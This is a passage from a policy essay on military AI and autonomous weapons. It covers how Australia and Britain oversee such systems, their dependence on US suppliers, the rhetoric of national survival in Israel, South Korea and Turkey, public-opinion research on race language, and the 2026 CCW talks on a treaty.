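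When control is spread over many stages, each group may assume that another has caught a problem. Lawyers rely on the testers' results, testers rely on the designers' description of how the weapon will be used, and the commander relies on all of them. Israeli officers relied on the early check of Lavender's list in much the same way.

No public record shows that an Australian legal review has delayed or changed an autonomous system. Australia does not publish its reviews, so this may have happened in private. Ghost Shark's first prototype arrived a year early, which makes a long delay unlikely, though an unarmed prototype raises few legal questions.

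In the clearest case of an Australian check stopping a drone, the armed forces briefly stopped using small drones from the Chinese company DJI in August 2017, then suspended them again in 2023 for a security audit. Neither decision had anything to do with the laws of war. The 2017 decision came about a week after the US Army banned the same drones, so Australia may have copied even that safeguard from the United States.

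During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Australian Hornet pilots called off bombing runs when what they saw did not match their briefing. The campaign was American-led, but they flew under Australian rules, and operating with American forces did not stop them from refusing. A weapon that chooses its own target would remove this human review.

### Britain's plan: the money comes before the rules

*The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), from the UK government, treats speed as the main test of success. It repeats a judgement from the previous year's defence review that whoever gets new technology to the troops fastest will win. The plan allocates more than £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years (often given as over $6.6 billion in American coverage). Of that, £1.5 billion is for a "hybrid navy" of crewed and uncrewed vessels. Another £1.8 billion goes to a Digital Targeting Web, which will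 connect the sensors that find targets, the people who choose among them and the weapons that strike them. General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the review, told MPs that he would rather have called it the "digital kill web", according to Drone Wars' *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*.

The plan's dedicated AI projects are much smaller, at about £300 million, or 0.1 per cent of the £298 billion defence budget for the period. A third of the AI money goes to Taskforce RAID, the British half of the new partnership with the Pentagon. RAID reports directly to the head of the armed forces, has special "permissions and operating freedoms", and works in sprints of six to nine months on subjects that include drone swarms and combining intelligence from many sources. Nine months is enough to show that a program works in the conditions its makers expected, but probably too short to find out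 how a swarm behaves when an opponent has had time to study it.

When the plan came out, the British government had promised policies on "Dependable AI" and "Responsible Use of AI" but had not yet issued them. Although the ministry had published an internal directive on dependable AI in 2024, the taskforce received its money and freedoms before the new rules that will govern it were in place.

Other targets do less damage to testing than they seem to. Defence Secretary Wes Streeting told a Washington audience in October that Britain aims to cut the time from concept to contract from six years to two for new equipment, and from three years to one for adaptations (*UK Defence Secretary Wes Streeting Calls for Renewed US-UK Defence Innovation Partnership*, 2026). Most testing takes place after a contract, so a government could meet those targets by shortening committee meetings. Streeting's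 best example of speed was RAVEN, a missile launcher that took four months. It put an existing, well-tested air-to-air missile on a truck, whereas a new target-recognition model would have no such testing record.

Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces use AI. They argue that rapid investment without these measures could undermine the security it is meant to provide. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, similarly criticises secrecy, private contractors and weak safeguards.

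The word "mandatory" matters because the ministry can waive its own directive. If Parliament wrote a testing requirement into law, even a taskforce with special freedoms would have to obey it. The law could apply only to software that helps to choose targets or guide weapons, so that it wouldn't hold up harmless software, such as a program that schedules lorry repairs.

Openness about test results is harder to arrange, because a report listing the weather in which a British drone mistakes a tractor for a tank would help Russia. The Ministry of Defence could show such results to a few members of parliament with security clearance, and publish which systems it has tested and which it has exempted. This would not satisfy everyone who wants to know how the weapons perform, but it would make skipped tests harder to hide.

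### The kill switch

Cole and Wilkinson report worries in Westminster about a "kill switch". The phrase suggests that someone in Washington could ground the British air force by pressing a button. There is no public evidence of such a button, and the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied in March 2025 that the fighter has one. A supplier usually has subtler ways to stop a customer, and some work much faster than others.

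Withholding spare parts is the slowest way for the United States to weaken another country's forces. It cut off Iran's supply after the 1979 revolution, yet Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades. Withholding data works faster. An F-35 relies on files that describe enemy radars, and British and Australian staff prepare theirs at a laboratory on an American air base in Florida. Without new files, the aircraft would still fly but would gradually recognise fewer threats.

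If a supplier cuts off support, AI can stop working much sooner than a fighter jet. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers can end the service in seconds. If the customer has a copy on its own servers, the copy keeps working but falls behind because it gets no improvements. A defence ministry that worries about a kill switch should therefore care a great deal about where its software runs.

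In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and to Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen countries. The government later lifted the restriction (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). According to Defence Online, a British minister used the episode to argue that Britain must build its own AI. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, concluded that the country cannot rely on its allies.

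Ukraine has also had American-supplied services interrupted during war. The United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces reported that their Starshield satellite terminals had stopped working above roughly 160 km/h, which disrupted their fast drones without anyone needing physical access to them. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026) notes that reports differed on whether the White House, the Pentagon or Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the terminals, was responsible. Musk said the US military decides such limits.

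Britain's dependence on the United States is growing. Ministers have announced a partnership with Palantir, the American company behind Maven, under which the defence ministry will look for work worth up to £750 million over five years, some of it on the Digital Targeting Web (UK government, *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*). Cadwalladr, Young and Colbert (2026) counted at least 34 Palantir contracts across the British state, including one covering management services for the nuclear deterrent. They quoted critics who called the reliance a "gaping national security vulnerability".

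The United States also depends on Britain. British companies make about 15 per cent of each F-35, and RUSI's *If there is a 'kill switch' in the F-35* (2025) argues on that basis that any such switch is "as likely to be British as American". But it also quotes the air power specialist Justin Bronk as saying that complete independence from the United States would probably take "a decade of vast investment". Tinline (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* that Britain can develop AI without giving up its autonomy or the alliance.

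The fear of a kill switch has not led Britain to refuse American systems until it has its own, which could slow fielding. Britain signed the AI partnership with the Pentagon three months after the Anthropic cut-off. It reacted similarly in 1962, when the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile on which Britain had staked its nuclear force, and Britain bought a different American missile, Polaris. In 2026 the fear has led Britain to spend on its own technology as well as on American technology, and both kinds of spending put systems into service.

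### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier's power to withdraw can also protect people. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The project followed a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander. By July 2025 the archive held about 11,500 terabytes, much of it in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to help choose targets for air strikes.

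Microsoft announced in May that a review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. It ordered another review after the August report, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

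This was a real restraint, and Microsoft imposed it without a government order. It depended heavily on journalists and protesting employees. Microsoft says it does not look at its customers' data, so it could not easily have found out by itself.

The decision did not restrain much, though. A buyer with several possible suppliers and seven weeks' notice can usually switch, and the unit reportedly moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the article. Sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including those for cybersecurity. No report since has attributed a fall in the number or speed of Israeli strikes to the decision.

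A supplier's withdrawal would hurt more if its software were hard to replace, as Maven or the Digital Targeting Web would be. But suppliers of such systems have the most to lose from offending a defence ministry and seldom look for reasons to leave. Customers can also learn to avoid suppliers that impose conditions. After Microsoft's decision, a careful ministry would prefer a contract that rules out any interruption, or would build its own cloud, and either choice would remove the check that comes from a supplier's ability to withdraw.

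### How a change in Washington reaches its allies

American rules once made allied forces more careful. In 2012 the Pentagon published one of the first national policies on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. An ally that bought such a weapon also benefited from the review.

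The Pentagon's priorities have since changed. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half. In January 2026 he issued an AI strategy that directs the armed forces to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release and sets up a board that can waive many internal requirements. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its operators want. It did not repeal the 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, but a smaller testing staff with less time will find fewer faults.

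Allies feel this in several ways, and none of them requires a British or Australian minister to change a rule.

One way dependence sets the pace is through the software itself. If the Pentagon accepts an update after a month of tests, an ally that uses the same software must either accept it too or run a different version from American forces. NATO's purchase of its own version of Maven in 2025 took about six months. The Minab strike suggests that an ally should check the age of its own target files before relying on such a system. The main error there was old information, and American tests of the software would not show how old a British or Australian target file is.

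Shared work can also tie Britain to the American pace. The Pentagon's AI office, which has to carry out Hegseth's strategy, is now RAID's partner. British engineers who want their system to work with an American one will probably have to deliver it on the American timetable.

The Pentagon's terms for its suppliers also matter. Hegseth's strategy requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and the dispute went to court. If the largest customer punishes suppliers that set limits, fewer suppliers will offer products with limits to any customer. Britain could still write its own restrictions into a contract, but the supplier would have less reason to build in features that enforce them.

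Human review could shrink in both the British and American armies while the official wording stayed the same. British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, a phrase that the United Nations Association's British branch finds vague, according to Agora. The American phrase is no more exact. A review of five minutes or ten seconds could comply with either policy.

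Allies that depend on the United States can still reject some American practices. Britain and Australia banned cluster munitions under a 2008 treaty that the United States never joined. The treaty lets them fight alongside countries that still use these weapons. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on the boats were illegal. *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* (Martin, 2026) describes how Prime Minister Keir Starmer annoyed President Trump in 2026 by limiting Britain's part in the Iran war.

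All of these were visible decisions that a minister could make once and defend. Few decisions about software are like this. A ban on a type of bomb stays in force until someone repeals it, but a targeting program changes with every update, so a ministry that wants to keep its own standard has to test each one. Britain and Australia could do that, but it would require money and time, and they would sometimes have to use an older version than the Americans during a joint operation.

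### Pooling technology

Middle powers could depend less on the United States by relying more on each other. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can keep a meaningful choice between American and Chinese AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help bring them together.

Britain, Italy and Japan are already jointly developing a fighter in the Global Combat Air Programme, which includes investment in AI. The Strategist's *Through cooperation, Australia and South Korea can lead* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for uncrewed systems. South Korean shipyards would build them cheaply, Australia would provide vast seas for testing, and the two countries would share data, autonomy software and standards. The article also lists obstacles. South Korea focuses mainly on North Korea while Australia looks across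 the whole Indo-Pacific, their export controls and procurement rules differ, and they would need to agree on human oversight.

How well pooling would work depends on the kind of AI. The software that lets a drone recognise a vehicle can run on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars, as drone wreckage in Ukraine has shown, so a group of middle powers could build it. The largest language models, which armies increasingly use to sift intelligence and plan operations, need far more computing power and talent, most of which is in the United States and China.

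Winter-Levy and colleagues treat pooling as one of several possible strategies and distinguish possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. If the gap stays small, a country can download a good enough model and has less need to pool. If progress is fast and the gap grows, Washington will have the means and the motive to restrict access, and a slow-moving coalition may never catch up. In that case, they suggest that a country's best strategy may be to control something the American industry needs, such as part of the chip supply chain. They consider supply-chain leverage useful in almost every future they examine, but do not claim the same for jointly built models.

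Pooling also creates a new dependence on partners, who can leave, block an export or insist on their own requirements. Joint projects often take longer than national ones. The extra time could improve safety if the partners used it for testing, but they might not.

The most promising thing for Britain and Australia to share may be tests of American updates. Each could check part of an update, such as its performance in Arctic weather or over tropical islands, and exchange the results. Neither would need to match American technology to do this, and both would learn more about what they were buying. The American export exemption already allows much of the necessary data to move between them, but they would still need American consent to share it with South Korea or Japan.

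## What governments say about national survival, and what follows

Australian ministers mostly justify their spending on uncrewed weapons as a way to become more self-reliant, which Marles distinguishes from self-sufficiency. Leaders in Israel, South Korea and Turkey use stronger language, presenting AI or home-built weapons as necessary for national survival or as a chance to catch up that will not come again. A minister who believes this may cut trials short, but leaders also talk this way to get budgets through parliament, so their words alone do not show that anyone rushed testing.

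### Super-Sparta, a generation behind, full independence

On 15 September 2025 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told a finance ministry conference in Jerusalem that Israel was "in a sort of isolation" and would increasingly have to adapt to an economy with "autarkic characteristics", meaning a more self-sufficient one. According to Times of Israel's *'A misunderstanding supposedly shook the stock market'* (2025), he called autarky the word he hated most, but said Israel had to adapt because other countries might block its arms industries. Jewish Insider (2025) reported him saying that there was "no choice" and that Israel would need to be "Athens and super-Sparta". Share prices in Tel Aviv fell. After the backlash Netanyahu said the defence industry was already "soaring" but that Israel still had to "achieve security independence", according to Breaking Defense's *Amid embargoes,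 how independent can Israel's defense industry be?* (2025).

South Korean President Lee Jae Myung told parliament on 4 November 2025, when he presented the 2026 budget, that a new trade order and the AI revolution had brought the country to a crossroads where "we must seek national survival" (full speech in English in Asia Business Daily's *President Lee*, 2025). He said that a country that was a day late in the industrial era fell a month behind, but that in the AI era "being a day late means falling a generation behind". This passage was about the economy. On defence he appealed to pride, arguing that a country that spends 1.4 times North Korea's annual GDP on its forces should not rely on others to defend it.

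Turkish politicians have long said that the Ottoman Empire missed the industrial revolution and that the republic must not miss the digital one. *The Political Economy of Industrial Policy in Turkey* (2026), from IPC, a research centre at Sabancı University in Istanbul, also calls the country's industrial policy a story of missed opportunities and lists at least eight high-tech plans, laws and programmes since 2010.

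President Erdoğan's recent speeches focus more on independence. On 8 May 2026 he promised to work until Turkey had a "fully independent" defence industry, according to his own party's account, AK Party's *We will work incessantly until we achieve the goal* (2026). In June he called digital capacity a critical multiplier of military and political power, according to TURKSAM's *Türkiye Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026).

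Dumanlar thinks Turkey, India and South Korea produce arms for visibility as well as survival, because a country that can make and export advanced weapons looks powerful. If so, some of the talk of survival may be about status.

### Three accounts of the talk

Talk of national survival could cause hurried decisions, justify decisions that a government has already made, or help to sell budgets and weapons. These explanations lead to different predictions.

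| Account | When leaders should talk this way | What they should say | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes hurried decisions | Before the decision | A threat and a deadline | The plan stays as it was |
| It justifies decisions already made | After the decision | The existing plan, with a graver reason | A new and different plan soon follows |
| It sells budgets and exports | Before a vote, at an arms fair or in front of investors | Prices, jobs and customers | Leaders talk the same way when they have nothing to sell |

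A single speech can both justify a programme and win support for it. Comparing the dates of speeches and decisions shows only when leaders spoke publicly, so it cannot rule out earlier private fear. A president might be frightened in July, approve a programme in August and give the speech in November. The speech would then justify a decision that fear had caused.

### The speeches and the dates

Lee's speech is the easiest to test. MLex's *South Korea's Lee calls for swift passing of 'budget bill'* (2025) reports that he did not change the details of the budget first unveiled in August. The figures were therefore at least two months old when he spoke of survival. They included 10.1 trillion won for AI, three times the 2025 amount, and 66.3 trillion won for defence, a rise of 8.2 per cent. The defence increase was the largest in six years, according to eNCA's *South Korea to triple AI spending,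 boost defence budget* (2025).

Lee was also trying to win support for the bill. He asked parliament to pass it by the legal deadline and said he wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top four defence powers. Parliament met the deadline but trimmed the defence increase to 7.5 per cent, so his appeal to survival did not win him the full increase.

The government then proposed a much larger defence increase of about 11 per cent for 2027. American pressure and the wish to take back wartime command explain this increase better than a delayed effect of the speech does. Ten days after the speech, South Korea and the United States published a joint statement that included Lee's plan to raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP.

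Much of what Netanyahu called for had also begun before he spoke. The Israeli defence ministry opened its AI administration in January 2025. The same month, it ordered thousands of heavy bombs from the Israeli company Elbit, and a plant to produce raw materials that Israel had been importing. Those dates fit the justification account.

In December 2025, three months after the speech, Netanyahu announced that Israel would spend 350 billion shekels (about $110 billion) over ten years on an independent arms industry. That fits the causal account better, because it was a new and larger commitment. Germany had by then lifted the partial arms embargo it imposed in August, so Israel made the commitment even after one of the main reasons for the alarm had gone. But a ten-year plan is hardly rushed, and this one is mostly about factories. Yaakov Amidror, a former national security adviser to Netanyahu,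 told Breaking Defense that Israel would never build its own F-35s or submarines but could depend less on others for munitions and spare parts. Israel can make more munitions at home without testing its AI systems any less.

The speech frightened investors. The next day, Netanyahu told them to "get onboard now because we're about to take off". Israel would make weapons "first for ourselves" and then for export, according to Israel Today (2025).

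Erdoğan's timing closely fits the sales account. He made his promise of full independence at the close of SAHA 2026, an Istanbul arms fair where companies signed 182 agreements worth $8 billion, including $6 billion in direct exports. A month earlier, he had opened new factories for the missile maker Roketsan and said the main goal was to produce high-technology weapons faster and in greater numbers, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye eyes faster, greater high-tech defense production* (2026). In February, he spoke of digital sovereignty while opening plants for the defence software company Havelsan, according to Daily Sabah's *Erdoğan touts digital sovereignty as Türkiye ramps up defense buildup* (2026). His industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, told parliament "We did better than what we were denied" while presenting his ministry's 2026 budget, according to Yüzde 100 Yerli's *We did better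 than what we were denied*.

But presidents spend much of their time at ceremonies, and ministers have to present budgets, so their speeches would tend to coincide with sales whatever they meant. Turkey's independence in arms also depends on export orders. The causal account has a different problem there, because Turkish governments have been publishing plans to catch up for more than a decade, and talk that hardly changes cannot explain why a decision came in one particular year.

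### Where the talk touches a safeguard

All these decisions concerned money and factories, and none is known to have shortened a test or removed a review. The closest links between urgent talk and looser rules come from less prominent remarks.

In April 2026 Ahn Gyu-baek, then South Korea's defence minister, told researchers at the state weapons laboratory that the ministry would lower unnecessary institutional barriers (Ministry of National Defense, *Lower Barriers and Ensure Conditions for Unhindered Research*, 2026). Two months later he told a seminar that "to win future wars, we must dramatically restructure the military", citing a shrinking population and North Korea's combat experience in Russia's war (Herald Business, *War paradigm shifting fast*). The causal account would have the dramatic language come before the promise to remove barriers, but here it came after, although Ahn may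 well have said similar things earlier.

Ahn's promise is as vague as Baram's complaint about bureaucracy in Israel. Outsiders cannot tell whether a ministry has cut paperwork or trials until it publishes a list of the steps it has dropped.

The clearest case is the United States, where Hegseth's January 2026 strategy contains both the warning against slowness and the board that can waive requirements. Because the language and the looser rules appeared together, the dates cannot show whether one caused the other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) favours the justification account for American civilian AI, arguing that officials and companies use national-security language strategically to resist regulation. One of its examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. A foreign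 rival is useful to politicians who already dislike regulation, but that does not mean the rival is invented, and some of these politicians may believe what they say.

### Does race language change minds?

This research began with a warning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). The paper distinguished an actual race from the story of a race, and argued that either could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or make conflict more likely. It is five pages long and includes no experiment. Eight years later, *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, still made the same point as a prediction.

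Researchers could test this directly with a simple experiment. They would tell half of a group of officers or officials that a rival was ahead, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone how much testing or human review they would give up to field a weapon sooner. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies survey ordinary citizens, mostly Americans, and usually ask whether their country should build a weapon at all.

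GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that leading analysts thought an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read an article urging the United States to stay ahead of China, which made little difference to their views. Others read an article in which Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and their agreement that the country should invest more in military AI fell by 27 per cent. A similar warning that quoted Stephen Hawking on the good of humanity had no clear effect.

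The only message that worked was a warning against racing. But the comparison group had also read that an arms race was under way, so the experiment could measure what the articles added to race language but not the effect of race language itself.

Public support for military AI rises when people are told that other countries are developing it. In a 2018 survey cited in *Adopting AI* (2023), 30 per cent of Americans supported developing AI for warfare, and 45 per cent did if adversaries were developing it. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a similar shift in a Gallup poll about autonomous weapons, with support rising from 39 to 53 per cent and opposition falling from 48 to 32. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults for the poll in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

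A gain of 14 or 15 percentage points is large, but it may not show that fear clouds people's judgement. Someone can, without contradiction, oppose being the first to build a weapon but support building one to match a rival, as many people do with nuclear weapons.

*AI on the Battlefield?* comes closest to testing the effect on safeguards. In an experiment with 2,500 Americans, news that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons raised support for them. The paper concludes that security concerns can override opposition to such weapons. That explanation does not fit the result for allies well, because an ally's weapons are not a threat. People may have taken an ally's choice as a sign that the weapon was acceptable, or they may have disliked being left out. In this study, news of competition did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

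The evidence from other countries is thinner. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China (*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*). Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference to people's views. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did change their views, and the effect was similar in all four countries. The experiment did not vary whether the enemy was ahead in technology, so it bears only indirectly on the fear of falling behind.

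Some critics doubt that such experiments measure anything lasting. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries were doing so. Charli Carpenter, who had run an earlier survey, replied in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that leading questions can almost always move people, so the result was weak evidence about the public's conscience. Her objection is fair for studies of conscience but less damaging for studies of rhetoric, because a speech about national survival is also meant to lead its listeners. Still, people's reactions to a speech or a survey question don't show what they will think a month later.

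Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, have since found that people oppose autonomous weapons for different reasons. Many object on moral grounds, while some are concerned about outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A government could presumably change the second group's minds by persuading them that the weapon was accurate, but it would have to show test results as well as cite a threat.

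Most people choose safety rules over speed when surveys ask them to weigh the two. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 per cent of American adults want to keep such rules even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 per cent would rather go faster. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026), surveyed 2,702 registered voters that April and framed the trade-off in terms of China, and a majority still preferred stricter rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between packages of rules, and on average people in every country preferred safety to innovation. But all three surveys asked about AI in general, and people may answer differently about weapons.

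*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country. Yet people who saw AI as more dangerous were also more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that some people see the danger as a reason to have the technology. A leader who calls AI a matter of survival is appealing to this way of thinking. In Europe, distrust of Russia was also associated with greater support. These are correlations, however, and the survey covered Britain but not Israel, South Korea, Turkey or Australia.

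Even a clear effect on public opinion would be weak evidence about the people who set test schedules. Officers know more than the public about how weapons fail and have to stand next to them, which could make them harder to rush. They also hear more about rivals, which could make them easier to rush. Fernández Domingos and Han found signs that players in a race, who had heard no speeches, copied a rival's unsafe moves.

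### Survival as a reason for care

Lee chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI six weeks before he told parliament that a day's delay could set the country back a generation. He said that if AI led to human extinction, it would probably be because countries had failed to create universal norms to match the change. He also warned of an "AI-driven arms race" and advised countries to "compete for national interests, but cooperate for the benefit of all". Asia Business Daily published the speech in *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*.

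In the same debate, Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, said that AI in nuclear weapons and uncrewed systems put humanity's future in question, because a machine has no conscience and nobody can hold it to account. That month her government announced A$1.7 billion for Ghost Shark undersea drones. Erdoğan, too, has promised that Turkey will help set "human-oriented" AI standards at the United Nations, according to the Turkish presidency's *We are determined to build a great and strong Türkiye*.

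Governments' statements about safety should be tested the same way as their statements about survival. When Lee spoke at the UN, South Korea had already hosted a REAIM summit and co-sponsored its first resolution on military AI. He listed both, so the speech mostly justified and advertised what his country had already done. A pledge on standards at a Turkish AI summit likewise requires no sacrifice until someone proposes a standard that a Turkish company would fail.

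South Korea offers better evidence that a government can talk about national survival and still add a safeguard. Twelve weeks after Lee's budget speech, lawmakers from both main parties filed the bill on military AI, and the defence ministry supports it. The ministry's plan for the border includes a review at each stage. In the June speech about winning future wars, Ahn also said that "technology alone is not enough" and that reform needed trained people, new institutions and public trust. The bill was still pending in November, and nobody knows how strict its testing rules will be.

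South Korea also has reason to treat an unsafe weapon as a literal threat to its survival. If an automatic system fired into North Korea because of a false alarm, like the one caused by a flock of birds in 2022, it could start the war it was built to prevent. A minister could use that argument to secure another year of trials for an air defence system. The argument would be much less useful for defending human review of targets, which mostly protects people on the other side.

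## How far middle-power diplomacy restrains autonomous weapons

A country that fears its neighbour's weapons can buy more of its own or try to get both sides to accept a limit. Middle powers have put a lot of work into limits, drafting most of the UN proposals on autonomous weapons since 2023. The General Assembly has adopted their resolutions by wide margins, but their most ambitious proposal failed in November 2026 because it went to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus.

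### How one country can stop 127 others

The CCW is a 1980 framework convention whose limits on weapons are in five protocols, each covering one category, such as blinding lasers or explosives left behind after a war. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. The parties adopted the fifth protocol in 2003 and have been discussing autonomous weapons since May 2014.

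The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes only if nobody objects. Each of the 128 parties therefore has a veto, including Israel, Turkey, South Korea, Australia and Britain. Human Rights Watch (2024) says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used the rule to block talks on a binding treaty.

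Requiring consensus makes sense because a treaty that the main producers of a weapon reject does little to limit that weapon, and because a country is more willing to join talks when it knows it cannot be outvoted. The method worked in 1995, when the parties banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. Russia, China and the United States all eventually accepted that protocol. But many generals think that autonomous weapons will decide a war, which few thought about lasers.

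Consensus also lets countries keep quiet. There is no roll call, so a government that dislikes a proposal can leave the objecting to Russia.

### September and October: a text and a vote

An expert group chaired by the Netherlands spent three years on the elements of a possible agreement. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced on 5 September that all 128 parties had accepted the result. The draft that preceded the accepted text combined bans on some weapons with rules for those that remained legal, a structure that Bonnie Docherty praised in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Under this structure, states might ban a drone that hunts for people in a city but allow a torpedo drone to attack warships for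 a few hours in a defined stretch of sea.

States reached agreement only after American and Russian diplomats had removed or weakened provisions that most countries wanted, according to Løvold. Campaigners were already unhappy with the draft. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), written in August, criticizes states for not dealing with weapons that target people.

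In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, with 25 days of talks and a finished draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee dealing with the question, then offered a draft mandate that moved the deadline to 2028 and provided 15 days of talks in each of the two years, only five more in total.

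On 29 October a committee of the General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution asking the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it.

Countries could vote for the resolution without supporting a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a binding treaty or a voluntary code. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have called for binding rules.

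### November: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference, which the CCW parties hold about every five years, opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Russia began by blocking the agenda. A clear majority supported Schialer's mandate early in the week, and about a dozen countries wanted the shorter deadline. The text then changed as follows, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

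| When | What the draft asked the expert group to do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
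| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates apparently did not know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework. Each change was a concession by the majority. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

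Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. The main points do not depend on Løvold, though. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, also attributes the weak result to Russian opposition and reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

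The loss of the word "negotiate" may matter less than the headlines suggested. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty five years later. The bigger loss is that states have not agreed what kind of text the group is elaborating. According to Jurist, the group will draft the text in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will states decide whether to make it binding. Russia or the United States can block a binding version at that point, after two more years of work.

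Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that it could also be viewed less favourably.

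The seven sponsors also had a veto, and could have refused the weak mandate, let the expert group lapse and taken the subject to another forum. In 2011 about 50 countries rejected a US-backed CCW protocol on cluster munitions because it was weaker than the treaty many of them had already joined. In 2026 the sponsors had no treaty of their own to protect, and walking out would have left them without even the weak mandate.

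### Where Britain, France, Germany and Canada stood

None of these four countries joined the seven. France and Germany proposed a political declaration instead of a treaty in 2017, and later moved towards bans on weapons that cannot be used lawfully and rules for the rest. Their later position is close to that of the seven on substance, but it leaves open how binding the rules should be.

Britain has long argued that existing law is enough, and its case is stronger than campaigners usually allow. If a Russian operator sent the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia to a petrol station with no military use, the laws of war already forbade that, and a new protocol that Russia had not signed would have changed nothing. The best argument for a protocol concerns armies that do try to obey the law. An officer who launches a weapon that will choose a target three hours later must judge the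 danger to civilians without knowing the target. A protocol could specify how large an area the weapon may search and for how long, which the existing treaties do not.

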